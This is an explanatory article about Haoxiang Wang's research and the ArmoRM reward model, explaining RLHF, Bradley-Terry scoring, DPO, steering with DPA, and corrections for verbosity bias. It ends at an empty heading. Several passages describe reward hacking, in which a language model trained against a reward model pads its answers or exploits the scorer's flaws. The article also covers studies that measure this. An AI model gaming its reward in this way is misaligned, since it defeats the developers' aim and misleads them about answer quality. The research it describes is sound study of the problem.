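# Haoxiang Wang and ArmoRM: reward models built from named objectives

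## Haoxiang Wang's research and the reward models it started from

Haoxiang Wang is a machine-learning researcher who received his PhD from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2024. He and Wei Xiong are joint first authors of ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), an open reward model released in May 2024. A reward model scores answers to prompts as a stand-in for human judgement, and developers use the scores to train a language model or to select among its answers. Most reward models give a single number without reasons. ArmoRM scores an answer on 19 named objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and then combines those scores with weights that depend on the prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argued that people should be able to check how a reward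 model arrives at its scores, since it stands in for them.

### From learning theory to language models

Wang came to reward models late, from a background in theory. After a double major in physics and in statistics and computer science, Wang started a doctorate at Illinois in 2019 under Han Zhao and Bo Li, studying how models fail in conditions unlike those of their training. The dissertation, *Reliable and efficient machine learning under distribution shifts* (Wang, 2024), divides the problem into changes in the task and changes in the data.

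Wang, Zhao and Li studied learning across tasks in *Bridging Multi-Task Learning and Meta-Learning* (2021). Multi-task learning trains one model on several tasks at once, while meta-learning trains a model to learn a new task from a few examples. The dissertation treats both within one framework using the neural tangent kernel, which approximates the training of a very wide neural network by a much simpler problem.

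The data side includes domain generalization, which means training a model in several environments so that it also works in new ones. Models usually fail at this because they rely on a shortcut. For example, an image classifier that identifies cows by the grass behind them will fail on a beach. In *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022), Wang, Haozhe Si, Li and Zhao gave two algorithms for finding features that stay stable across environments. They proved, under a particular assumption about how the data arise, that the number of training environments one algorithm needs grows with the number of misleading feature dimensions, while the other needs only a constant number. In *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), Wang and Balasubramaniam extended the approach to regression and to problems with many classes. Other researchers also publish as Haoxiang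 Wang, but the same Illinois email address appears on this work and on the ArmoRM paper. A reward model that scores long answers highly because they are long relies on a similar shortcut, and a good part of Wang's later work addresses that problem.

Wang held summer internships at Waymo in 2021, with Amazon's quantum-computing team in 2022 and at Apple in 2023. According to a mirrored copy of Wang's CV, the Waymo project aimed to make perception systems more robust with a mixture of experts. In this design, a small gate decides how much each of several specialist components counts for each input. ArmoRM weighs its objectives with a gate of this kind, so the Waymo project may have been a first step towards it. That connection is a guess, because the mirrored CV is the only source for the project's subject.

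Wang turned to language-model alignment in February 2024 with Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), a method for steering one language model with a vector that represents how much the user values each objective. Wang classifies DPA as multi-task learning in the dissertation, which makes sense if each objective counts as a task. ArmoRM followed three months later. Wang did most of this work on reward models in a few months at the end of a PhD. In June 2024 Wang joined NVIDIA Research and worked there on Cosmos, a family of open models for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. By April 2026 Wang had moved to Luma AI, which builds models that interpret and generate images.

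### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer, or that a reward model scores highly in their place. Xiong, Dong and Yang (2024) describe the three steps of the standard version in a recipe for training reward models: collect preferences, train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model.

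A preference consists of a prompt, two answers and a verdict on which answer is better. In one example from Xiong and colleagues, a user wants a girlfriend to cook more often. The chosen answer suggests telling her how much the user appreciates the effort that goes into a meal. The rejected one is "Have you considered making an effort to create more harmonious interactions?" The verdict doesn't record why the chosen answer won or by how much. People are asked only to choose because they often struggle to grade a single answer accurately and find it easier to pick the better of two, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues note in *RLHF Workflow* (2024).

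To get from verdicts to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the probability that A wins is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability because only the gap between the scores matters. A score of 2 on its own therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good or bad.

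To train a reward model, developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the whole network to make the verdicts in the data as probable as possible under the formula. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the winner. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if people chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. If they chose B, training moves the two scores towards each other and eventually raises B's above A's.

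In the third step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is η times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current model and the starting one. The divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities have drifted apart, and η sets how strong the penalty is. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It is hard to tune and keeps up to four large models in memory at once: the model being trained, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model, and a "critic" that estimates future reward.

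The penalty exists because the reward model is only a proxy. Optimizing too hard against it can lead to reward hacking, where the trained model earns high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers. Wang and colleagues give the example of verbosity bias, the tendency of a reward model to score longer answers higher regardless of quality. A language model trained against such a reward model pads its answers, and the developer can't tell from a single score whether padding raised it.

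In the spring of 2024, a Bradley-Terry model was the natural starting point for an open project. Such models are no longer the only option. *G-Core* (2025), a paper on RLHF software, describes generative reward models, which write their judgement as text and can reason before giving a score. *OpenRLHF*, by Hu, Wu and colleagues, covers both RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a check on the answer replaces the learned judge.

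### RLHFlow and its open recipe

That project was RLHFlow, which publishes open-source code, tutorials and models for RLHF. Its site includes the March 2024 recipe by Xiong, Dong and Yang and the post that introduced ArmoRM on 29 May 2024. Wang is the only listed author of that post. *RLHF Workflow*, by researchers at Salesforce and Illinois, came out between the two. Its core contributors, listed in random order, were Hanze Dong, Xiong, Bo Pang and Wang.

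Dong and colleagues wanted to close the gap between "offline" and "online" training. Most open projects trained offline, using a fixed set of preferences, often over answers that other models had written. As training proceeds, the language model moves away from anything that set covers. They cite Anthropic's early work on Claude, in which the trained model gave its answers, on average, more than exp(25) times the probability that the starting model did, a factor of about 72 billion. Online training collects new preferences over the model's own latest answers. Anthropic and Meta had both reported gains from online training, but had not released all the data and details that others would need to repeat it.

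An open project could not afford human judgments on every new batch, so Dong and colleagues used a reward model instead. They trained it from Meta's Llama-3 8B Instruct on ten open datasets, which by their count hold about 849,000 pairs. Based on the annotators they list, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, rather than people, judged about two-thirds of those pairs.

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024), with Yifei He and Wang as joint first authors, presents a method for training reward models when labels are scarce. A reward model trained on a small labelled set predicts the winner in unlabelled pairs. The method adds only the confident predictions to the labelled data, retrains the model, and repeats the process for several rounds.

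The team released two models for judging answers. The first, sfairXC's *FsfairX LLaMA3 RM v0.1*, is a Bradley-Terry model and, according to its model card, was the best open reward model on RewardBench on 20 April 2024. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The second is a pairwise preference model, which takes both answers at once and predicts the letter A or B. The team shuffled the order of the answers in training so that the model would not favour whichever came first. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which involve mathematics and code, the pairwise model was right 94.7% of the time, against 86.4% for the Bradley-Terry model. On the deliberately tricky "Chat Hard" pairs, both were right only about 65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

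For the online loop Dong and colleagues nevertheless used the Bradley-Terry model. Ranking eight answers takes eight scorings, whereas comparing every pair among them takes 28, and it is easy to subtract a penalty for length from a score. The loop goes as follows:

1. Fine-tune the Llama-3 8B base model on example conversations to get a starting model.
2. Take 20,000 prompts and have the current model write eight answers to each (the paper gives sixteen in one place), half of them with more randomness than the other half.
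3. Score the answers, and keep the best and the worst for each prompt as a new preference pair.
4. Retrain on all the pairs so far with direct preference optimization (DPO), then return to step 2 with new prompts, for three rounds in all.

DPO replaces PPO by expressing the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Under the penalised objective above, the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r/η). Solving for r gives η times the logarithm of the ratio of the ideal model's probability to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in Bradley-Terry, which uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The language model's probabilities can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss, and the training step needs neither a critic nor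 a separate scorer. DPO still needs preference pairs, and the reward model is used to label new ones.

Wang worked mostly on the scoring models. According to the credit statement from Dong and colleagues, Wang started the training code for the pairwise model, ran experiments on both it and the Bradley-Terry model, collected and cleaned the prompts, and wrote much of the section on reward modeling. Dong produced the released Bradley-Terry model and Xiong the pairwise one.

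The results, as of 2024, for models of the same size:

| Llama-3 8B model | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled win rate, %) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Chat-Arena-Hard (win rate, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Online DPO, three rounds | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |
| Meta's own Instruct version | 22.9 | 8.16 | 20.6 |

Using open data, an academic-scale team had trained a model that beat Meta's own chat version of the same base model, at least on these tests of conversation. Its scores on mathematics, knowledge and coding tests held roughly steady or rose. Dong and colleagues write that they could push the AlpacaEval score to 44.8, but only with a sharp drop on academic benchmarks, and they warn that small models can overfit tests like AlpacaEval.

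The table also doesn't isolate the effect of online training, because the two models were trained on different data. The offline model trained for one epoch on Nectar, a ready-made preference dataset, while the online model used different prompts, with labels from the team's own scorer. When Dong and colleagues instead ran the online loop with UltraRM-13B, an earlier open reward model, the resulting model scored 20.7 on AlpacaEval, below the offline baseline, and 24.3 on Chat-Arena-Hard, slightly above it. On AlpacaEval, training on fresh answers seems to have helped little without a good scorer.

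Even the better reward model slightly favoured longer answers. Across answers to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation with length of 0.06, against 0.19 for UltraRM-13B. The training loop picks the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight answers and repeats this three times, and the trained model ended up writing much longer answers than the starting model. Subtracting 0.001 from the reward for every character cut the average answer from 656 to 382 on the paper's measure of length. It raised the AlpacaEval score from 31.3 to 38.1 but lowered the Chat-Arena-Hard score from 29.1 to 22.1, which made Dong and colleagues suspect that Chat-Arena-Hard favours long answers.

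A fixed penalty per character is crude because it penalizes a mathematical proof far more than a greeting. Dong and colleagues list reward models with several outputs as a direction for future work, and cite DPA as an example. ArmoRM is a model of this kind, and Wang and colleagues initialized it with the parameters of the Llama-3 8B Bradley-Terry model.

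## The case for scoring answers on separate named objectives

A single score comes without reasons, so nobody can check whether people care about the qualities that raise it. Wang and colleagues therefore want a score that splits into parts. In their example, 40% of an answer's high score comes from helpfulness and 60% from length. The developer can see that the model may have a verbosity bias, and can correct it by changing the weights so that the whole score comes from helpfulness.

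This works only if the parts add up to the score the model uses. ArmoRM's do, because its final score is a weighted sum of its 19 scores. Sample code on ArmoRM's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, checks the sum and picks out the three objectives with the largest weights.

Other conditions are harder to meet. Each score has to measure the quality it is named after. The scores also have to be distinct, because lowering the weight on length does little if the helpfulness score rises with length too. Finally, a bias is visible only if it has its own objective. None of the 19 objectives is "sounds confident", so a bias towards confident answers would be hidden in the other scores.

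Wang and colleagues also object that the Bradley-Terry model can't represent cyclic preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. ArmoRM has the same limitation, because it still gives each answer to a prompt a single final score, and ranking answers by score can't produce a cycle.

### What pairwise choices throw away

Pairwise labels also lose information when they are derived from absolute ratings, as they are in some recent datasets. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated each answer on honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness, instruction-following and overall quality. Developers then turned the ratings into pairs by comparing the overall scores, or the average of the other four. A pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Wang and colleagues see no justification for assuming that this loss is harmless, so they train on the ratings themselves.

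The size of a gap is only useful if raters use the scale consistently, and people find grading harder than choosing. Some evidence also suggests that the gap isn't worth much by itself. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report results for a pairwise method that keeps the gap by requiring a bigger difference in score when one answer is much better. With 400,000 training pairs, the method raised the RewardBench average of a reward model built on Gemma 2B from 68.2 to 70.2, but lowered the average of one built on Mistral 7B from 76.3 to 74.5. With 40,000 pairs, the Gemma model gained 1.9 points and the Mistral model lost 5.7. ArmoRM's case for ratings therefore depends more on the separate objectives than on the finer scale.

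### Fitting the 19 objectives

ArmoRM's first training stage is simple. Wang and colleagues take the Llama-3 8B Bradley-Terry model from the RLHFlow project and remove its output layer. What remains, the backbone, turns a prompt and an answer into a list of 4,096 numbers. A new linear layer multiplies these by 19 sets of weights, one for each objective. Each set is a "head", and its output is the predicted rating. Training minimises the squared error:

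minimise over W the average of ‖Wᵀf(x, y) − r‖²

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, f(x, y) the backbone's 4,096 numbers, W the weights and r the list of true ratings. The double bars and the square mean "add up the squared errors". If the true ratings are 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.5 for verbosity, and the layer predicts 0.65 and 0.7, the loss on that answer is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

The general method can also train the backbone, but Wang and colleagues froze it. That reduced the stage to ordinary linear regression with about 78,000 weights, which they solved on a CPU using stored features.

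The objectives come from eight datasets:

| Dataset | Rated answers | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | is safe |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following, readability |
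| Prometheus | 200,000 | score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | judge's score |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | none of its own (shares UltraFeedback's instruction-following) |

The scales differ, so Wang and colleagues map them all linearly onto the range from 0 to 1. A 3 on HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4 becomes 0.75. BeaverTails only records whether an answer is safe, so its labels become 1 or 0.

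No answer has all 19 ratings. A HelpSteer answer has five, and the loss omits the other fourteen. Because the backbone is frozen, each head learns only from the datasets that include ratings for its objective. The code-readability head has trained only on answers to coding prompts. ArmoRM will still produce a code-readability score for a poem, but it isn't clear what that score means.

Some objectives look like duplicates. Helpfulness appears twice, and HelpSteer's correctness is close to UltraFeedback's truthfulness. Wang and colleagues kept them separate because different judges had applied different rubrics. Two hundred people in the United States rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback. Keeping them separate was careful, since merging them would assume that both sets of judges meant the same thing, but it makes the explanations harder to read. A developer may find that an answer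 scored higher than another on one kind of helpfulness and lower on the other. Four of the heads (the overall score, Prometheus's score, overall quality and the judge's score) don't correspond to a specific quality. If those heads get most of the weight, the developer learns that the answer was good but not what made it good.

### Letting the user choose the weights

Wang and several of the same co-authors had already tried out the part of the argument about steering with DPA. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that users disagree. If two out of three users prefer one answer and the third prefers another, a model with a single reward learns the majority's preference and doesn't serve the third user.

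DPA gives each answer a reward vector, r(x, y) = (r₁, …, r_k), with one number per objective. It represents a user by another vector, v = (v₁, …, v_k), which states how much each objective counts and may contain negative numbers. The reward for that user is

R(x, v, y) = v₁r₁(x, y) + … + v_k r_k(x, y)

The vector v always has length 1, meaning that its squared entries add up to 1. Doubling every weight would not change the ranking of answers, so only the direction of v matters, which explains the name.

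In an invented example with two objectives, helpfulness and verbosity, answer A scores (4, 4) and answer B scores (3, 1). A user who cares only about helpfulness has v = (1, 0), so A wins by 4 to 3. A user who dislikes padding might have v = (0.8, −0.6). Then A gets 3.2 − 2.4 = 0.8 and B gets 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, so B wins. A is one point more helpful but three points wordier, so B wins whenever the penalty on verbosity is more than a third of the weight on helpfulness.

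DPA doesn't just choose between finished answers. It trains one language model to read v in its system prompt, the standing instructions ahead of the user's message, and to write an answer that suits it. Training aims for the highest average reward over prompts and over the directions that users might ask for. Wang, Lin and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B:

1. They trained a reward model with ten outputs on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, using the same kind of regression as ArmoRM. For "helpfulness" they averaged four UltraFeedback ratings, including honesty and truthfulness. For "verbosity" they used HelpSteer's rating.
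2. They drew user directions evenly between (1, 0) and (0.71, −0.71). They never rewarded verbosity, because it already tends to rise with helpfulness.
3. For each prompt they drew five directions and had the current model write 16 answers for each. They kept the answer with the highest R and threw away the other 15.
4. They wrote the direction into the system prompt and fine-tuned on the kept answers. About 15% of the data was original UltraFeedback answers, to limit forgetting.
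5. They repeated this for four rounds, alternating between two halves of the prompts and restarting each time from the same checkpoint. A round took about 60 GPU hours.

The starting checkpoint couldn't read directions, so the first round's answers came from a model trained with SteerLM, an earlier steering method.

On 2,000 held-out prompts and ten directions, DPA offered a better trade-off between helpfulness and verbosity than SteerLM or Zephyr-β, a DPO model trained from the same checkpoint. Each round improved on the one before. But the same reward model that had picked the training answers also scored this test. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, DPA still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo rate answers differently. DPA therefore gives effective control over helpfulness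 and verbosity as its reward model measures them.

SteerLM users specify target scores, such as helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. There may be no answer that meets them, since a very short summary of *Romeo and Juliet* can't be very helpful, and the model may then behave unpredictably. A user who gives a direction instead avoids this problem by requesting the best answer available. Another earlier method, rewarded soups, trains a separate model for each objective and blends their weights on request, which requires storing all the models.

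More recent work tries to avoid asking users for numbers. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), Yifan Wang, Mu and colleagues train a reward model with unnamed components, using only pairwise choices. They fit it to a new user by adjusting only the components' weights, based on 50 of that user's choices, which raised accuracy on a personalization test by 25.8 points. This method steers a reward model, whereas DPA steers the language model itself, so the results aren't directly comparable. But 50 choices may be easier to supply than a vector, especially with 19 objectives instead of two.

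ArmoRM keeps DPA's regression and weighted sum but takes the weights from the prompt instead of the user. The ArmoRM paper doesn't train a language model on a reweighted score, so DPA is the closest these researchers came to showing that a developer can steer a language model by changing the weights.

### Whether the heads match their names

Each head predicts a rater's grade. ArmoRM's honesty head, for example, estimates how GPT-4 would grade an answer for honesty, so if GPT-4 overrates long answers, the head does too. UltraFeedback and Prometheus supply three-quarters of ArmoRM's rated answers, and Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-based models produced most of the ratings in both. The heads are also limited by the backbone, which had learned to predict overall preference, because a linear head can only use information already in the 4,096 numbers the backbone outputs. Wang and colleagues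 don't report how well each head predicts ratings it hasn't trained on, which would be the most direct check.

Wang and his coauthors report that most of the objectives correlate strongly with verbosity. The raw scores for length and helpfulness therefore overlap, although the 60/40 example treated them as separate entries, and ArmoRM has to correct for this before combining them.

Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, a software library for looking inside reward models, to compare ArmoRM with a single-score model of the same size from Skywork. The comparison used about 695 RewardBench pairs in four groups: helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. For each group, Nadaf listed the ten network components that contributed most to each model's scores. Between groups, these lists overlapped by 43% to 67% in ArmoRM and by 82% to 100% in the Skywork model, which suggests that ArmoRM handles the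 qualities more separately. However, in a test on three pairs, Nadaf found that a component's contribution was a poor guide to its causal effect on ArmoRM's score. Swapping the component's activity between the better and the worse answer changed the score by an amount almost unrelated to that contribution.

Nadaf also measured the angles between the directions that represent the four qualities inside each model. The cosines for ArmoRM ran from 0.34 to 0.95, where 1 means the same direction, so at least two of the qualities are nearly indistinguishable in that model. In another test, ArmoRM scored confident wording above hedged wording with the same content. The 19 labels would not reveal this sort of unnamed bias, but the test used only two pairs. Most of Nadaf's analyses average the 19 heads into one, so they can't show whether any particular head measures the quality it is named for.

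Splitting a score into parts doesn't make the parts distinct. When Wang, Mu and colleagues trained five unnamed components in the usual way, the components behaved much alike, with an average correlation of 0.59. Adding penalties that pushed them apart cut the correlation to 0.01 but lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. ArmoRM has no such penalty, though it does have separate ratings for each head, which should help.

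### Named objectives against reward hacking

Zhang and colleagues tested whether scores on named objectives make a reward model harder to exploit. They trained reward models based on Gemma 2B, using Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs and human ratings from HelpSteer2. They then optimised a language model against each reward model, using prompts from a different source. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for true quality. If the training score rises while the gold score falls, the language model is hacking the reward.

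A method that separates only length from quality failed this test because its gold score fell under PPO. Averaging a single-score model with a separate multi-objective model kept the gold score rising. But the average did worse than the single-score model alone at picking the best of up to 405 answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weak heads. Good ratings are scarce because HelpSteer2 has only 20,000 rated answers and needed several layers of human checking. The larger sets depend on GPT models and may carry their biases.

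Their remedy, SMORM, trains both kinds of output on one shared backbone. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs plus the squared error on ratings, and the two datasets needn't share any answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, joint training gives a lower error than training either output alone, provided that the objectives on balance rise with overall preference. The multi-objective heads improved a lot (RewardBench averages, where guessing gives 50):

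| Base model | Source of ratings | Heads trained alone | Heads trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B | HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B | HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

On Gemma, heads trained on 240,000 GPT ratings were barely better than guessing, and heads trained on 20,000 human-rated answers did better. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that human ratings are worth more, but on Mistral the heads trained on GPT ratings did better.

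The jointly trained model also resisted hacking better than the alternatives, even when the developers used only its single score, so the protection came from training on the ratings. The separate scores were still useful for diagnosis. When Zhang and colleagues trained a language model against an ordinary reward model and graded its answers with SMORM's heads, only the complexity and verbosity scores rose, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. This is very close to what Wang and colleagues had hoped a split score would reveal.

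Zhang and colleagues also come closest to testing whether each head measures the objective it is named for, though they tested their own heads, not ArmoRM's. They used pairs from RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark, in which both answers have the same style but one contains an error. The correct answer should therefore score higher on correctness but about the same on complexity. When the heads were trained alone on HelpSteer2, the average correctness gap was 0.00, and the complexity gaps varied more than the helpfulness gaps. After joint training, the average correctness gap was 0.43 and the complexity gaps were close to zero.

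When a detailed answer was paired with a concise one, the jointly trained verbosity head gave the concise answer the higher score. Perhaps Zhang and colleagues entered verbosity as a penalty without saying so. Otherwise, joint training improved the ranking but reversed the meaning of the verbosity label, which would be a serious problem for anyone relying on the labels.

ArmoRM already had some of the benefit of joint training, because its heads use features from a backbone trained on pairwise choices. An 8B version of SMORM matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4 on the four main RewardBench categories using 20,000 rated answers, while ArmoRM used 585,000. But SMORM also started from a newer Llama model and used different preference pairs, so joint training may not fully explain this result.

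## How ArmoRM weighs its objectives and corrects for verbosity

The regression stage gives ArmoRM 19 scores for each answer, but ranking two answers requires a single number for each. Wang and colleagues think it would be too rigid to use the same 19 weights for every prompt, though that is the simplest solution. Safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily draw out a dangerous answer, and much less when a user wants help with a maths problem.

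An invented example with two objectives shows how a fixed weighting can fail. Safety has weight w and helpfulness has weight 1 − w. A user asks how to build a weapon. An answer that complies scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while a refusal scores 0.3 and 0.9. The refusal wins only if w is above 0.43. Another user asks for help with an equation. The right solution scores 0.8 on both objectives. The wrong one scores 0.7 for helpfulness but 0.95 for safety, because the safety head was never trained on maths and its scores there may be little more than noise. The right solution wins only if w is below 0.4, so no fixed weight ranks both pairs correctly.

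### The gating network

ArmoRM computes new weights for each prompt. Its gating network takes the 4,096 numbers that the backbone produces at the prompt's last token (a token is a word fragment that language models process). The network passes these through three hidden layers of 1,024 units and outputs 19 numbers. A softmax then raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, which gives non-negative weights that sum to 1.

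The backbone processes text from left to right, so the numbers it produces at the end of the prompt can't depend on the answer that follows, and all answers to the same prompt get the same weights. These numbers require no extra computation, because the backbone has to process the prompt anyway to score the answer.

Nobody tells the gating network which weights are right for a prompt. Wang and colleagues train it on pairwise choices from ten preference datasets, roughly a million pairs in all. These include conversations about harmful requests, 80,000 pairs from a dataset of step-by-step maths solutions and 50,000 pairs about code. The backbone and the 19 heads stay frozen. If R is the final score, the loss for each pair is

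−log( exp(βR_chosen) / [exp(βR_chosen) + exp(βR_rejected)] )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with an added scaling factor, β, which starts at 100 and changes during training. The loss needs β because R is built from scores that mostly lie between 0 and 1, so even a clearly better response leads by a small margin. A lead of 0.02 would give the better response only a 50.5% probability of being preferred without β, compared with 88% when β is 100.

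Training the network took less than ten minutes on one GPU. It used pairwise comparisons, the kind of data that Wang and colleagues had criticised. UltraFeedback appears in both stages, first as ratings for the heads and then as 340,000 pairs that no longer record how much better one answer was rated than the other.

The first version of the paper, from June 2024, has no separate test of the gating network. For the version published that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, Wang and colleagues trained a set of fixed weights in the same way and compared the two on RewardBench:

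| Accuracy (%) | Fixed weights | Gating network |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 62.3 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 92.5 | 97.3 |
| Prior sets (half weight) | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| Overall score | 84.9 | 89.0 |

Chat Hard accounts for 3.2 of the 4.1 points gained overall. Safety, the authors' example of why weights should vary, improved by only 2 points, and ordinary chat got slightly worse.

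Each of ArmoRM's 19 heads is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 numbers, so adding the heads together with fixed weights gives another weighted sum of those numbers. With fixed weights, then, the 19 heads can't rank answers in any way that a single head on the same backbone couldn't. The Bradley-Terry model that supplied the backbone has a single head and scored 83.6, 1.3 points lower than ArmoRM with fixed weights. Splitting the score into objectives seems to have added little accuracy until the weights could change with the prompt.

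The comparison doesn't show that the weights the gating network assigns make sense to a person. The network has about 6.3 million parameters, compared with 19 fixed weights, and it is trained only to rank pairs correctly.

### Subtracting verbosity

Because most of the objectives correlate with verbosity, setting its weight to zero wouldn't remove the bias. Helpfulness and the others would still rise with it, and a softmax can't produce a negative weight to cancel the effect. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust each objective before the weights apply:

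r′_i = r_i − λ_i r_verbose

Here r_i is the score on objective i, and r_verbose is the output of the head trained on HelpSteer's verbosity ratings. The penalty λ_i is set so that r′_i has zero correlation with r_verbose across a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the solution would be a simple formula:

λ_i = Cov(r_i, r_verbose) / Var(r_verbose)

This is the slope of the line that best predicts objective i from verbosity, so the adjustment keeps only the part of the objective that verbosity can't predict. Wang and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values. With that measure, there is no such formula for λ_i, so finding it takes a numerical search.

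The final score is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores. Each objective adds its own penalty on verbosity, and together these penalties usually make verbosity's final weight negative. The following invented example has three objectives and assumes that λ is 1 for verbosity itself, which cancels that objective's own contribution. The paper doesn't specify how ArmoRM handles verbosity's own λ.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity |
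|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from the gating network | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Penalty λ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Final weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.42 |
| Scores of answer A (long) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Scores of answer B (short) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Verbosity's final weight is 0.1 − (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1) = −0.42. A beats B by 0.78 to 0.67 before the correction. The correction lowers A's score to 0.48 + 0.21 − 0.378 = 0.312 and B's to 0.42 + 0.21 − 0.168 = 0.462, so B, the shorter answer, wins.

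### What the correction may miss

The correction works on predicted verbosity, not on length. If the verbosity head misjudges an answer, the penalty will be wrong as well.

Zero correlation on UltraFeedback also doesn't guarantee zero correlation elsewhere, for instance on the answers of a language model that has started to pad. Even on UltraFeedback, the guarantee covers each adjusted objective separately and not the final score, because zero Spearman correlations don't have to stay zero when the scores are added up, and the weights change from prompt to prompt. Correlation across a whole dataset also partly reflects that some prompts call for longer answers than others, but a reward model only has to rank answers to the same prompt.

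Zero correlation with verbosity may be the wrong target. A longer answer is sometimes better because it includes a proof step or a drug warning that a shorter one omits, and removing all correlation penalizes that useful detail as if it were padding. The λ values are the same for all prompts, so the total penalty varies between prompts only because the gating network weights the objectives differently.

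Both versions of ArmoRM that Wang and colleagues compared include the verbosity correction, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. They also didn't train a language model against ArmoRM's score, which would have shown whether the model still learned to pad its answers.

Nadaf provides a little outside evidence. On three pairs of answers that differed in length, ArmoRM showed almost no preference for either length (an effect of −0.02 standard deviations), while the single-score Skywork model preferred the shorter answers (−1.13). In a second test, Nadaf shifted each model's internal activity in a direction associated with verbosity, and ArmoRM's score fell very slightly while Skywork's rose. Skywork's results on the two tests conflict, which is a reason not to rely on either test. The second test also used a plain average of ArmoRM's 19 heads, without the gating network or the verbosity correction,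 so it can't show that the correction works.

### ODIN's separate length head

Three months before ArmoRM, *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) took a different approach to the same bias. Its reward model has two heads on one backbone, one for quality and one for length. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the sum of their outputs. An extra loss term pushes the length head to correlate with the number of tokens in the answer and the quality head not to. Another pushes the two heads' weights towards being perpendicular. Chen and colleagues then discard the length head and use the quality head to train language models.

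ODIN needs no verbosity ratings because it counts tokens. It also trains the backbone, which can learn to represent quality and length separately. ArmoRM instead subtracts one already trained head from the others, so in this respect it is closer to an ordinary length penalty. Chen and colleagues tried such a penalty, deducting a fixed amount per token, and found that it helped less than separate heads. They suggest that it removes only the linear part of the relationship between reward and length.

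On held-out pairs, Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. People had preferred the longer answer in 66% of these pairs, so some loss of accuracy was likely. Where they had preferred the shorter answer, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still worse than guessing.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues trained language models against their reward. They used PPO and a simpler algorithm, ReMax, and compared models whose answers had similar average lengths. GPT-4 generally rated the models trained with ODIN higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, and eight college students preferred them too. However, ODIN is the length-only method that later failed Zhang and colleagues' reward-hacking test, although its gold score rose modestly when the reward model only picked the best of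 many answers.

### Reading the weights as an explanation

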